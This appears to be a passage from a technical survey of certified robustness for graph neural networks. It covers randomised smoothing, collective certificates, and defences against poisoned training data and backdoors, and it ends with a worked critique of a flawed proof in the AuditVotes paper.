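| A node two steps away, with one path | 8% |
| A node two steps away, with two paths | 14.7% |

The target's own features reach it without crossing an edge, so only blanking can stop them. A certificate requires Δ to be below one half. At these settings, Δ is too large if the attacker controls the target, so even a unanimous vote gives no certificate. The 55% guarantee in the example therefore holds only if the attacker cannot control the target.

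The formula is exact for up to two rounds, because the paths from one node share no edges. Longer paths can overlap, and the formula then overestimates the risk, which keeps the certificate valid. For several attacked nodes, Scholten and colleagues prove that Δ is at most 1 − Π(1 − Δ_w), where the product is over the nodes whose messages are most likely to arrive. If each of those messages has a 20% chance of arriving, a 75% vote share certifies the prediction against one attacked node, and a unanimous vote certifies it against three. For nodes two steps away with one path each, the same vote shares certify it against three and eight.

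A drawback of blanking is this ceiling on the number of attacked nodes a certificate can cover. The noise settings and the graph fix it in advance, however one-sided the vote is.

The method needs few samples because an error of one percentage point in the vote share shifts the guarantee by only one point. On Cora-ML, Scholten and colleagues found no benefit from using more than about 2,000 samples. Certification took 17 seconds, plus 8 seconds to prepare the graph, compared with up to 25 minutes for flip certificates.

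Removing edges also leaves the attacker fewer paths. A preprocessing step that cut Cora-ML from 15,962 directed edges to 14,606 left accuracy at about 80% and significantly improved the certificates against attacks from two steps away. These certificates assume that the attacker changes features only after the preprocessing and cannot influence which edges are removed.

If the target node is safe from attack, the defender can also run the node's original features through the GNN without any edges and add the result to the ordinary output. This improved the balance between accuracy and robustness, but the guarantee no longer covers attacks on the target's features.

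Scholten and colleagues kept the test nodes out of the training graph, unlike the usual setup on Cora. When training includes the test nodes' features, a network that ignores edges can memorise the labels that a GNN predicts for those nodes. This network would be highly accurate, and messages from other nodes could not affect its predictions, which would make the certificates look better than they are.

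The defender must know the graph and the number of message-passing rounds but doesn't need to know the weights. Scholten and colleagues call this "gray-box". The method assumes the attacker can't add edges, because new edges could create any number of new paths.

### Adding noise to selected nodes only

Blanking removes everything about a node even if the attacker can change only part of it, and random flips on every node disturb the whole graph when the attacker may control just one node. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) combines the two methods to certify against an attacker who can change at most r nodes, and by at most a set total amount, such as 40 deleted words.

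The noise has two stages:

1. Select each node independently with probability s.
2. Add noise, such as random flips, to the features of the selected nodes only.

An extra column in the feature matrix X marks the selected nodes, and f may use it.

The noise selects all r attacked nodes with probability s^r. In the other copies, at least one attacked node keeps its exact features and is marked as having no noise. Such a copy can come from the original graph or the attacked graph, but not both. The votes on the original graph therefore give no evidence about these copies of the attacked graph, and in the worst case A loses all of them.

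With Δ = 1 − s^r, the defender computes the certificate as follows:

1. Compute (p_A − Δ)/(1 − Δ). This is the lowest share that A can have among the copies in which the noise selects every attacked node.
2. Put this share into the existing certificate for the second-stage noise, which gives a lower bound on A's share after the attack.
3. Multiply the bound by 1 − Δ. If the result is above one half, the prediction is safe.

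Suppose s = 0.8, p_A = 0.9, and the attacker may delete words from one node. Then Δ = 0.2, and A's share in step 1 is 0.7/0.8 = 87.5%. With p_minus = 0.6 and p_plus = 0.01, each deletion can multiply the rivals' share, initially 12.5%, by up to 1.65. Two deletions leave A with at least 66% of these copies, or 52.8% of all copies. Three could leave it with as little as 35% of all copies, so the certificate covers two deletions.

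At the same vote share, flips on every node would cover three deletions. Blanking the selected nodes would cover any change to one node, because 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Hierarchical smoothing is therefore worthwhile only if it gives f better inputs. It leaves 20% of the nodes untouched, unlike flips on every node, and keeps some of the words on the rest, unlike blanking.

Scholten and colleagues found that these better inputs improved results when they smoothed a graph attention network on Cora-ML. The unsmoothed network had an accuracy of about 80%. For an attacker who can delete 40 words from one paper, flips alone preserved ordinary accuracy but certified fewer predictions, while blanking alone certified more but lowered ordinary accuracy. Hierarchical smoothing reached combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy that neither could match. Its advantage was clearest when the attacker could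 make large changes to a few nodes. Both accuracies had a standard deviation of about three points across data splits and training runs, so small gaps in their plots mean little.

One of the best settings on Cora-ML was s = 0.81. This limits any certificate to three attacked nodes, because 0.81⁴ is below one half.

Besides sampling and computing the certificate for the second-stage noise, the method only requires computing the power s^r. The experiments used 11,000 copies per certificate. The defender needs no access to f's internals, but should train f on inputs with the same two-stage noise and the extra column. The method also works with Gaussian noise, and on images, where pixels take the place of nodes. The method has no advantage over ordinary smoothing if the attacker can change every node.

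### Counting the nodes that survive one attack

So far each certificate has protected one prediction. A defender may also want to know how many predictions remain correct, or at least unchanged, if an attacker alters the graph once. The simplest method is to count the nodes whose separate certificates cover the attack. This count is valid but pessimistic, because it allows for a different altered graph for every node.

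Consider three nodes and one round of message passing. An edge joins nodes 1 and 2, and node 3 is isolated. Each node's certificate covers up to three deleted words, and the attacker may delete four in the whole graph. If we consider the certificates separately, they don't guarantee any of the predictions. But no single deletion can affect both node 3 and another node, so four deletions can change at most two predictions, those at nodes 1 and 2. At least one prediction therefore stays the same. Without the edge, at least two would.

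Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, turn this reasoning into an optimisation problem. They first published the method in 2021. For each node n, let k_n be the smallest number of edits that its own certificate does not cover. Let b_m be the number of edits at node m, and let t_n be 1 if the attacker may have changed the prediction for n and 0 otherwise. The attacker's best result is the solution to

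maximise Σ t_n

subject to: Σ b_m ≥ k_n · t_n for every n, summed over the nodes m that can affect n

and: Σ b_m ≤ the total budget, summed over all nodes

The certified count is the number of nodes minus the maximum. In the three-node example, the constraints are b₁ + b₂ ≥ 4t₁, b₁ + b₂ ≥ 4t₂, b₃ ≥ 4t₃ and b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≤ 4. The maximum is two, which leaves one certified prediction.

The problem is hard to solve exactly on a large graph because the variables are whole numbers, so Schuchardt and colleagues allow fractions. In the example, an attacker with five deletions could then use four on nodes 1 and 2 and the fifth to change a quarter of node 3, which lowers the certified count from 1 to 0.75. Fractions only give the attacker more options, so the lower bound stays valid. On Cora, the loss from allowing fractions was at most 4.3% for the budgets small enough to solve exactly too. Exact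 solutions took up to 94 hours, even though no budget exceeded 12 deletions.

Using flip certificates or, in the last row, a certificate that analyses the GNN's internals, they measured these average certified radii:

| Data and attack | Separate certificates | Collective certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, deleted words | 7.18 | 351.73 |
| Reuters, deleted words | 6.54 | 265.62 |
| WebKB, deleted words | 8.08 | 309.32 |
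| Citeseer, added words | 17.12 | 971.36 |

Citeseer is a citation graph, and the other two are graphs built from text collections. The "average" in these figures is a mean over attack budgets, not over nodes, with each budget weighted by the fraction of nodes certified at that budget. A few nodes that survive very large attacks can therefore dominate it. If 80% of nodes withstood up to 10 deletions and 10% withstood up to 1,000, the average would be about 465, although a typical node withstood only 10.

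The certificates are easier to compare at a fixed fraction of nodes. On Cora-ML, the collective certificate covered at least half of the nodes against up to 39 deleted words, compared with up to 6 for separate certificates. This is still a large improvement, although the covered nodes include wrongly classified ones.

Once the separate certificates are ready, the optimisation adds little time if the attacker can make only one type of edit. It took 0.29 seconds on Citeseer, 2 seconds on Cora-ML and 336 seconds on PubMed, a graph of 19,717 papers. Certifying word and edge deletions together on Cora-ML took 107 seconds.

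The defender can also add limits that the separate certificates ignore, such as a cap on the number of edits at each node or on the number of nodes the attacker controls. With 1,000 edge deletions on Cora-ML, allowing only one deletion per node more than doubled the certified fraction.

The method works with any kind of separate certificate and needs the GNN's weights only if those certificates do. Better separate certificates directly improve the collective result. On Cora-ML with 21 deleted words, the method certified 88.3% of nodes for a network with Soft Medoid aggregation, compared with 76.9% for a GCN.

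The count is reliable only if all the separate certificates hold at once, so the defender should divide alpha by the number of nodes, as when certifying a whole test set of images.

The advantage disappears if the attacker can add edges. In a GNN with two rounds, one new edge can bring any node within reach of any target. The defender must therefore assume that any node can affect any other, and the collective certificate reduces to one that counts edits in the entire graph. Schuchardt and colleagues say edge additions are inherently harder to certify and less relevant in practice. The claim about relevance is doubtful, because many known attacks insert edges, and a fake account can often create links more easily than it can delete other people's.

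### Matching the noise to what each prediction needs

Some GNNs, such as APPNP, draw on the whole graph for each prediction, even without an attack. Nearby nodes still influence APPNP's predictions much more than distant ones. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, call such models "softly local". Their method uses a different noise distribution for each prediction or group of predictions, adding little noise to the parts of the input that matter most to those predictions and more elsewhere.

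For Gaussian noise, each coordinate d gets its own standard deviation σ_d. Dividing every coordinate by its σ_d turns the noise into standard Gaussian noise, and the ordinary theorem then gives the condition

Σ δ_d² / σ_d² < (Φ⁻¹(p_A))²

where δ_d is the change in coordinate d. A change therefore costs the attacker more where the noise is stronger.

Suppose a model makes two predictions from an input with two regions, and each prediction depends mainly on a different region. Each prediction is smoothed with noise of σ = 0.25 in its own region and σ = 1.0 in the other, and each has a vote share of p_A = 0.9. To change one prediction, an attacker needs a shift with an l2 norm of at least 0.32. To change both, the attacker needs a norm of at least 0.44, with the shift divided between the regions. If σ were 0.25 everywhere and the vote shares were the same, the certificates could not rule out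 a single shift of norm 0.32 changing both predictions.

The same kind of optimisation as before finds the largest number of predictions that one attack could change. The weights 1/σ_d² replace a strict list of the nodes that can affect each prediction. As the noise outside a prediction's neighbourhood grows without limit, the weights there approach zero, and the method reproduces the collective certificate for small neighbourhoods.

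For words and edges, the exact flip certificate becomes too slow when many entries have different flip probabilities. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore average f's score for A instead of counting votes, and measure both the mean score μ and its variance v. For each noisy copy, let the ratio be its probability under the attacked graph divided by its probability under the original. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, A's mean score stays above one half after an attack as long as

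average ratio over copies of the attacked graph < 1 + (μ − 1/2)² / v

When flips are independent, the average ratio is a product with one factor per changed entry. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, which fits the optimisation problem for any number of flip probabilities.

With p_minus = 0.6 and p_plus = 0.01, each deletion contributes a factor of 1.63. If μ = 0.9 and v = 0.02, the limit is 9, so the certificate covers four deletions. If f outputs only 0 or 1, the same μ gives a variance of 0.09. The limit then falls to 2.8, and the certificate covers only two deletions, one fewer than the exact flip certificate. The method therefore works best when f's scores vary little from copy to copy.

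Schuchardt and colleagues tested localised smoothing on graphs by applying APPNP to Citeseer. To set the noise, they divided the graph into five clusters rather than counting steps from the target. For each cluster's predictions, they deleted words least often in closely related clusters. Localised smoothing gave higher accuracy and larger certified radii than using the same noise everywhere, especially against deletions. In some cases, accuracy was more than 7 percentage points higher. Both methods used the same number of copies, 500,000, which localised smoothing divided among the five clusters.

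This division mattered when the task was to label every pixel of a photograph, using a grid of 15 cells and separate noise for each cell's labels. Localised smoothing did better than uniform noise for the more accurate models when both had 10,240 samples per pixel, but it needed 15 times as many noisy images. When the researchers gave uniform noise the same number of images, uniform noise did better at most settings.

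The defender needs only f's scores and a reasonable guess about which parts of the input matter to each prediction. A bad guess lowers accuracy or the certified radius but does not make the certificate false. The method also assumes the attacker can use only one altered input, and that the total change to it is limited. The Citeseer experiment covered changes to words, not edges.

### Choosing and combining the methods

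The choice of method depends largely on what the attacker can change. If the attacker can rewrite whole nodes, message interception is the natural method, as long as the defender can trust the edges. If the attacker can change only a limited number of features on a few nodes, hierarchical smoothing is worth trying, although it adds a selection probability that the defender has to tune.

A collective certificate is useful when the total damage matters more than any particular prediction, such as when a platform wants to limit how many accounts one attack can mislabel. If the GNN uses only a few rounds of message passing, the defender can add a collective certificate to existing certificates with little extra computation. Localised smoothing is mainly useful when the GNN draws on the whole graph and there is enough computing time to sample several noise distributions.

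Some of the methods can be combined. Message interception gives stronger guarantees against distant nodes, and an attacker who controls only a few nodes cannot be next to every target at once. Scholten and colleagues therefore expect that using their certificates within a collective one could improve it significantly, but they did not test this.

None of the four solves the problem of added edges, so a defender who expects them still has to use random flips of the whole graph, which certify only small radii. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) addresses a related threat, in which the attacker inserts new nodes, and also relies on the limited reach of message passing.

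Other recent work changes the certificates that go into the count. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) bounds the effect of feature changes on a single node by analysing the GCN's internals, and a collective certificate can use those bounds. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) applies collective certification to altered training labels. It found that the ranking of architectures by robustness depended heavily on the dataset and attack strength, so defenders should compare architectures on their own graph.

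A defender can also avoid random noise. *AuditVotes* (2025) describes "de-randomized" smoothing, which divides a graph into fixed subgraphs and votes over them. If each inserted node appears in only one subgraph, it can change only one vote and reduce A's lead by at most two. A lead of seven votes therefore withstands three inserted nodes, and this guarantee has no sampling error. Using more subgraphs can make the vote withstand more inserted nodes, but it leaves each subgraph with less information and tends to lower accuracy.

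## Certifying against poisoned training graphs

The certificates so far hold for a fixed base classifier f. They don't protect against an attacker who changes the training data, because the defender then trains a different f. In the earlier four-node example, a node was red if its value exceeded 1, and node 3 had a value of 2. Suppose the defender had learned this threshold from labelled nodes, and a few false labels had raised it to 3. Node 3 would then turn blue, although nobody had changed its features or edges.

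In node classification, training and prediction often use the same graph, so adding a single citation can change both the learned weights and the test input.

### Smoothing the whole training procedure

The proofs behind randomised smoothing do not require f to be a trained classifier. As Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, point out, f can be any function with a yes-or-no output. It can therefore be the whole procedure of training a model and then classifying one test input. To collect a vote, the defender:

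1. copies the training set and randomly alters the parts that the attacker might change,
2. trains a model on the altered copy,
3. runs that model on the test input.

The likelihood-ratio method compares noisy copies of the clean training set with noisy copies of the poisoned one. The certified radius is measured in changed labels, nodes or training examples.

The obvious difficulty is computation. CERTIFY usually counts 100,000 votes, and each vote now requires training a model.

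### Flipped labels without retraining

Rosenfeld and colleagues apply the idea to an attacker who changes training labels, and who may choose different labels to change for each test input. The defender flips every training label with probability q. For two classes and a vote share of p, the prediction stays the same under r changed labels if

r ≤ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q))

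With p = 0.99 and q = 0.3, this covers four changed labels. The exact recipe for equal flips covers seven but takes more computation.

To avoid training thousands of networks, they fix the features in advance and train only a linear model on top, by least squares. The model's score for a test input is then a weighted sum of the training labels:

score = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ

Each label y is 0 or 1, and the model answers 1 if the score is at least one half. The weights α depend only on the features, so the defender computes them once. Suppose three training examples have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and labels 1, 1 and 0. The score is 0.8, and the answer is 1. If the first label flips, the score drops to 0.3 and the answer becomes 0, which the defender can work out without retraining the model.

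Sampling is unnecessary too. The noisy score is a sum of independent random terms, and the Chernoff inequality limits how often such a sum falls on the wrong side of one half. For any t > 0,

P(score ≤ 1/2) ≤ e^(t/2) · (the product over all labels of the average of e^(−tαy))

The defender finds the t that gives the smallest bound on the rival's vote share. This bound is guaranteed to hold, so the failure probability is zero.

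On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, an attacker could change an undefended network's answer on more than 99% of test images with at most 23 label flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues certified 81.3% of test images against 23 flips, using q = 0.0001. At that noise level, about 84% of the noisy training sets contain no flipped labels. By the formula above, certifying an image against 23 flips then requires the rival's vote share to be below roughly 10⁻¹⁸⁵. No feasible number of sampled votes could prove this, so here the Chernoff bound makes the certificate possible as well as saving time.

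On CIFAR-10, with q = 0.12 and features learned without labels, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 changed labels out of 50,000.

The proof requires features that do not depend on the labels, because otherwise a changed label could alter the weights α. It does not cover attackers who alter training images and leave the labels alone, since an altered image also changes α, although Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the defence extends to them. On a graph, a defender could average each node's features over its neighbours and fit the linear model to the averages, but the certificate would again hold only if the attacker left the edges and features alone.

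### Injected nodes

An attacker on a social network or shopping site can usually create accounts more easily than alter other people's. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can inject up to ρ new nodes, each with any features and at most τ edges. It cites an earlier attack that doubled the error rate by injecting one node with one edge.

The noise deletes whole nodes as well as single edges. Deleting an injected node removes all its edges at once. If the noise deleted only edges, it would have to remove every injected edge to undo the attack. Ten injected nodes with five edges each add 50 edges, and a certificate is possible only if all 50 disappear in more than half of the copies. This requires deleting over 98.6% of all edges.

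A simplified version of the certificate counts only the copies in which the noise deletes every injected node. Let P be the probability of this. These copies contain nothing from the attacker, so A and B keep their original vote shares among them. In the worst case, B wins all the others. A therefore stays ahead if

P · p_A > P · p_B + (1 − P)

If the noise deletes each node with probability 0.9, then P is 0.9 for one injected node, and A needs a lead of more than 11 percentage points. For three injected nodes, P is 0.729 and A needs a lead of more than 37 points. Copies in which an injected node survives but loses all its edges also help the defender.

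This calculation starts from the clean graph, but a defender who has only the poisoned graph needs to know that removing the injected nodes would not change the answer. By the earlier formula for deletion-only noise, a vote share above 1 − P/2 on the poisoned graph is enough to guarantee this. For three injected nodes, that threshold is 64%.

The method covers evasion and poisoning. For poisoning, each vote comes from training and predicting again on a noisy graph, and training skips isolated nodes so that an injected node without edges has no influence. A variant also leaves isolated nodes out of the prediction. Against ten injected nodes with up to five edges each, Lai and colleagues report certified accuracies of 35% for the main method and 55% for the variant. Two earlier methods that they adapted to this attack, the random-flip certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues and bagging over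 nodes, certified nothing. Bagging cannot account for the limit on edges.

If the noise deletes nodes with probability 0.9 and edges with probability 0.2, an original edge survives in fewer than 1% of copies, because both of its endpoints must survive too. As with heavy edge noise in evasion certificates, the result is useful only if it beats a classifier that ignores the edges.

### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern, called a trigger, in some training examples and later adds it to a test input. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears. A certificate must therefore cover changes to the training data and the test input together.

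Kato, Meguro and colleagues certify graph classification in *Flexible Noise Based Robustness Certification Against Backdoor Attacks in Graph Neural Networks*. Their attacker can change a limited number of edges in each of a limited number of training graphs, and up to the same number of edges in the test graph, but cannot change node features or labels. The defender trains 1,000 GCNs, each on a random bag of 50 graphs with randomly flipped edges, and each model votes on a noisy copy of the test graph.

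Drawing bags is not enough by itself, so the edge flips have to hide the triggers that remain. With ten poisoned graphs among the 150 or so training graphs of MUTAG, only about 1.5% of bags contain none of them, and the average bag contains three.

The method uses separate flip probabilities for present and absent edges, while the baseline uses one for both. With ten poisoned graphs and a one-edge trigger, the certified accuracies were:

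| Dataset | One flip probability | Two flip probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 63.15% | 71.05% |
| DHFR | 18.42% | 40.13% |
| NCI1 | 13% | 16% |

The MUTAG test set has only 38 compounds, so the gain there comes from three of them. All three datasets have two classes, so always predicting the more common class would be right at least half the time, whatever the attacker did. The results on DHFR and NCI1 are below that level.

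On AIDS, a fourth set of molecules, about 80% of test graphs remained certified even if the attacker put a one-edge trigger in all 500 training graphs. This is because the noise leaves little information in the edges. An edge appears in 50% of noisy copies if it is present in the original and in 40% if it is absent. The models must therefore rely mostly on something else, such as the node features, which the attacker is not allowed to change.

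The comparison with the baseline is also uneven. On every dataset, Kato and colleagues chose flip probabilities that add up to 0.9, the highest sum their search allowed. The baseline's search stopped at 0.4 for each probability, a sum of 0.8. A present edge was therefore 20 percentage points more likely than an absent one to appear in a noisy copy under the baseline, but only 10 points more likely under the new method. Some of the gain may come from this extra noise rather than from having two probabilities. The certificate also has a gap, because Kato and colleagues check only one split of the trigger into added and deleted edges and do not prove that their rule for choosing it gives the worst case.

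Rose and Oprea cover a wider range of attacks on images. Their framework separately specifies how many training images the attacker may alter, how much each may change, whether its label may change, and how much the test image may change. The defender draws a random bag of training images and then adds noise to the images, the labels or both.

The proof groups the bags by how many poisoned images they contain, bounds the damage for each number, and averages the bounds. For example, let 2% of the training images be poisoned, each by an l2 distance of at most 1, and let each bag contain 50 images drawn with replacement. About 36% of bags contain no poisoned image, so bagging alone cannot rule out a change in the other 64% of votes. This is too many for any certificate. If the defender also adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1, a bag with s poisoned images can change at most a fraction 2Φ(√s/2) −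 1 of the votes:

| Poisoned images in the bag | Share of bags | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 38% |
| 2 | 19% | 52% |
| 3 | 6% | 61% |
| 4 or more | 2% | about 70% |

The average is 29%, so A is safe if its lead exceeds 58 percentage points. Sharper divergences give a larger guarantee from the same grouping.

On MNIST-17, which contains only the digits 1 and 7, Rose and Oprea certified over 45% of test images against backdoors in 2% of the training images. An earlier method, which adds noise to the full training set without bagging, certified nothing useful when more than 0.5% of the training images had backdoors. The improvement is large, but 45% is still slightly below the accuracy of always giving the same answer. Label noise helped only on two-class problems, since the labels are all the model has to learn from.

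The experiments do not include graphs. The framework could suit graph classification, where each training graph is a separate example. In node classification, edges connect the training nodes, so one altered node can affect many examples, and the number of poisoned examples in a bag no longer limits the damage.

### Voting over fixed groups

Voting over fixed subgraphs also works against poisoning if the defender trains a separate model on each. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called PGNNCert. A hash function, which turns any text into a fixed but irregular-looking number, assigns every edge to one of S groups according to the names of its endpoints. Each group's subgraph has all the nodes but only that group's edges. The defender trains S separate GNNs, splits the test graph in the same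 way, and takes a majority vote.

Adding or deleting an edge changes one group, so it can spoil at most one vote and reduce A's lead over B by at most two. If A has 41 votes and B has 12, 14 edits leave A ahead by 27 to 26, and a fifteenth could make B the winner. With 42 votes for A, 15 edits could produce a 27–27 tie. If the tie-breaking rule favours B, the certificate still covers only 14 edits. In general, it covers

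(votes for A − votes for B − 1 if B wins ties) / 2, rounded down

The failure probability is zero. The count also works when training and prediction use the same graph, because a changed edge belongs to the same group in both.

An injected node with 20 edges could spoil 20 votes. The second version of PGNNCert therefore replaces each edge with two directed ones and puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same group. The node can then send messages in only one group and spoil only one vote, however many edges it has. But a changed edge between two existing nodes can now affect both endpoints' groups, so in node classification, a lead that withstands 14 injected nodes withstands only seven changed edges. In graph classification, each subgraph keeps only the nodes of its own group, so a changed edge still spoils only one vote.

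Li and colleagues describe the defence as covering arbitrary changes to edges, nodes and features, but it has two gaps. All S models learn from the same labels, so one false label could change every vote. Each training node also keeps its own features in every subgraph, so altering those features could change what all S models learn from that node. The proof limits only how a node's features influence other nodes.

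Jiate Li and Binghui Wang introduced these two ways of splitting a graph in AGNNCert, published in 2025. Li and colleagues list AGNNCert among defences against evasion. It divides the test graph and votes over the parts, so it does not by itself protect against poisoned training.

PGNNCert used 50 groups for node classification and 60 for graph classification, which limits the certificates to 25 and 30 edits even if the vote is unanimous. With a GCN, splitting by edges lowered ordinary accuracy from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML, from 86% to 83% on PubMed and from 99% to 88% on AIDS. Splitting by nodes lowered accuracy on AIDS by only three points.

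The small loss on Cora-ML may mean that its edges matter little. A paper has 5.6 neighbours on average, and dividing the edges among 50 groups leaves it with an average of 0.11 per subgraph. Most papers therefore have no neighbours in most subgraphs, where the models classify them from their own words. The right comparison is again a classifier that ignores the edges.

### Choosing between random and fixed groups

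The methods differ most in what the attacker may change and how many models the defender must train:

| Method | What the attacker may change | Models trained | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | training labels | one linear model | none |
| Lai and colleagues | new nodes with few edges | 1,000 in Li and colleagues' test | set by the defender |
| Kato and colleagues | a few edges per graph, in training and test graphs | 1,000 | 5% for the whole test set |
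| Rose and Oprea | images and labels, within set limits | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.1% per input |
| Li and colleagues | edges, nodes and some features | 50 or 60 | none |

Fixed groups work better when the attacker makes few edits but each may be drastic, such as injecting a node with thousands of edges. They also suit a defender who needs certainty or cannot train a thousand models. In Li and colleagues' tests with five edges per injected node, the node-based split certified more than both variants of Lai and colleagues' method, while the edge-based split certified more than one variant and less than the other. On Proteins, a graph classification dataset, the edge-based split certified 51.8% of graphs against five changed edges, compared with 20.5% for random bagging.

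Random votes handle small changes spread over many examples better than fixed groups do. A fixed group's vote counts as lost after a single edit, however slight, so PGNNCert with 60 groups can never cover more than 30 edits. Kato and colleagues' certificates for a one-edge trigger on MUTAG covered 82 poisoned graphs on average, but this result depends on very heavy noise and on their unproven assumption about which case is worst.

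If only the labels are at risk and good fixed features exist, the least-squares method is the obvious choice, since it needs neither sampling nor repeated training. Defenders can also certify GNNs against poisoning without voting. Rose and Oprea cite Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) and Gosch and colleagues (2026), who approximate the training process mathematically and solve an optimisation problem over the attacker's possible changes.

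## Checking whether a claimed certificate holds

A successful attack can show that a certificate is false, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it holds. Checking the proof and the sampling procedure is usually quicker than mounting an attack. *AuditVotes*, for example, reports very large gains for GNNs, but one of its two components relies on a faulty proof. The paper is due to appear in November 2026 at CCS, a leading computer-security conference.

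### Rewired graphs and discarded votes

Random flips can leave a sparse graph with far more false edges than real ones. With p_plus = 0.2 and p_minus = 0.6, each noisy copy of Cora-ML has about 788,000 false edges and 3,200 real ones. The first component of *AuditVotes* repairs each copy before the GNN classifies it. It scores every pair of nodes by the similarity of their features, removes edges between dissimilar nodes and adds edges between very similar ones. The simplest score divides the number of words that two papers share by the number that appear in either. The most successful, SimAug, averages several similarity measures, each with its own word weights learned from the edges of the training graph.

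The certificate still holds with the repair. In this threat model, the attacker can change edges but not features, so the similarity scores stay fixed. The repair and the GNN together form an ordinary base classifier, like a denoiser followed by an image classifier.

The second component discards low-confidence votes. The GNN gives each class a probability, and a noisy copy counts only if the highest probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.5 for certificates against deleted edges and 0.2 for those against added edges. According to the paper's first theorem, any such filter preserves the guarantee, so the defender may use a class's share of the retained votes in the standard certificate calculation for random flips.

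The reported certified accuracies against 20 changed edges are:

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary vote | SimAug | SimAug and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, deletions | 51.7% | 60.8% | 65.9% |
| Cora-ML, deletions | 48.8% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| PubMed, deletions | 58.7% | 66.2% | 66.9% |
| Citeseer, additions | 14.7% | 70.9% | 72.6% |
| Cora-ML, additions | 14.0% | 71.2% | 71.3% |
| PubMed, additions | out of memory | 80.0% | 80.0% |

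Most of the gain comes from the repair. The filter adds at most 5.3 points for deletions and 1.7 for additions. On PubMed it cannot affect the results for additions, because the highest of three class probabilities is always at least one third and a threshold of 0.2 therefore discards nothing.

### Why a share of the retained votes is not enough

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, preprint, September 2026) shows that the filter breaks the guarantee for Gaussian noise. Suppose the filter discards 90% of the noisy copies and class A wins 90% of the rest. Class A has then won only 9% of all copies.

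The radius formula needs class A's share of all noisy copies, including those the filter discards. Its proof compares how often noisy copies of x and of x + δ land in one fixed set of points. The points that are retained and labelled A form such a set, so the proof can limit how fast that set's share falls as δ grows. A's share of the retained votes is a ratio whose denominator, the retention rate, also changes with the input, so the same limit does not apply to it. In its proof for images, *AuditVotes* applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma to the fixed set but starts from this ratio, which is larger than the set's share of all copies whenever the filter discards anything.

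Khilji and colleagues give a one-dimensional counterexample with σ = 1. The classifier gives class 1 a probability of 1/(1 + 9^(−u)) at the point u, and the filter requires a probability above 0.9. It therefore keeps only copies below −1, which all vote for class 0, and copies above 1, which all vote for class 1. Two nearby inputs give these results:

| | Input −0.1 | Input 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies retained with class 0 | 18.4% | 15.6% |
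| Copies retained with class 1 | 13.6% | 16.1% |
| Retention rate | 32.0% | 31.7% |
| Class 0's share of retained votes | 57.6% | 49.2% |

At −0.1, the retained share of 0.576 gives a claimed radius of Φ⁻¹(0.576) = 0.191. By symmetry, however, the vote ties at 0, only 0.1 away. At 0.01, well inside the claimed radius, class 1 has already won. Using the shares of all copies gives the right answer:

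½ · (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½ · (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1

The retention rate barely changes in this example, so a defender can't make the shortcut safe by checking that the rate is roughly constant. A share of 18.4% changes proportionally much faster under a shift than a share of 57.6%.

Stricter filters make the error worse. If the filter keeps only copies below −3 or above 3, an input about 0.33 from the boundary has 90% of the retained votes, so the shortcut gives a radius of 1.28. Khilji and colleagues prove that for any share of the retained votes between 50% and 100%, there is a filter for which the boundary can be arbitrarily close to the input. That share alone therefore cannot justify any radius.

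A sound calculation keeps the same filter and the same predictions:

1. Choose the candidate class A from a first batch, as in CERTIFY.
2. Draw a fresh batch of n copies and count the discarded ones too.
3. Compute a lower bound on the fraction of all n copies that the filter retains with class A.
4. Compute an upper bound on the same fraction for the strongest rival. One such bound comes from the rivals' own counts. Another is 1 minus a lower bound on the fraction that is either discarded or retained with class A. Use the smaller.
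5. Put the two bounds into the general radius formula.

The procedure divides alpha among the three kinds of bound and needs no extra runs of the network. In 2022, Sheikholeslami and colleagues had already used the second bound in step 4, treating rejection as one of the classifier's outputs.

Khilji and colleagues prove that the shortcut is valid if the filter's retained region is convex, meaning that every point between two retained points is also retained. The two separate tails in the counterexample fail this condition, and there is no reason to expect a neural network's confident regions to meet it.

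### Testing the released image model

*AuditVotes* also applies its filter to CIFAR-10 images, with σ = 0.25 and a threshold of 0.9. Khilji and colleagues ran the released network on all 10,000 test images, with 10,000 noisy copies for each estimate. The filter kept 49% of the copies on average. The certified accuracies, including the invalid claims in the first row, were:

| Calculation | Radius 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
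|---|---|---|---|
| Retained share in the ordinary formula | 68.35% | 60.07% | 44.06% |
| Sound calculation with the same filter | 51.53% | 32.02% | 13.94% |
| No filter | 55.25% | 39.17% | 24.03% |

At radius 0.5, the filter appears to add 21 points but actually subtracts 7. Khilji and colleagues compared nine thresholds on 1,000 images and found that not filtering worked best. This held on the other 9,000 images.

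Their run is not an exact reproduction. *AuditVotes* reports 67.1% at radius 0.5, and its code does not fix the random noise. Random noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap of seven points over so many images, so the two evaluations probably differ in some other way.

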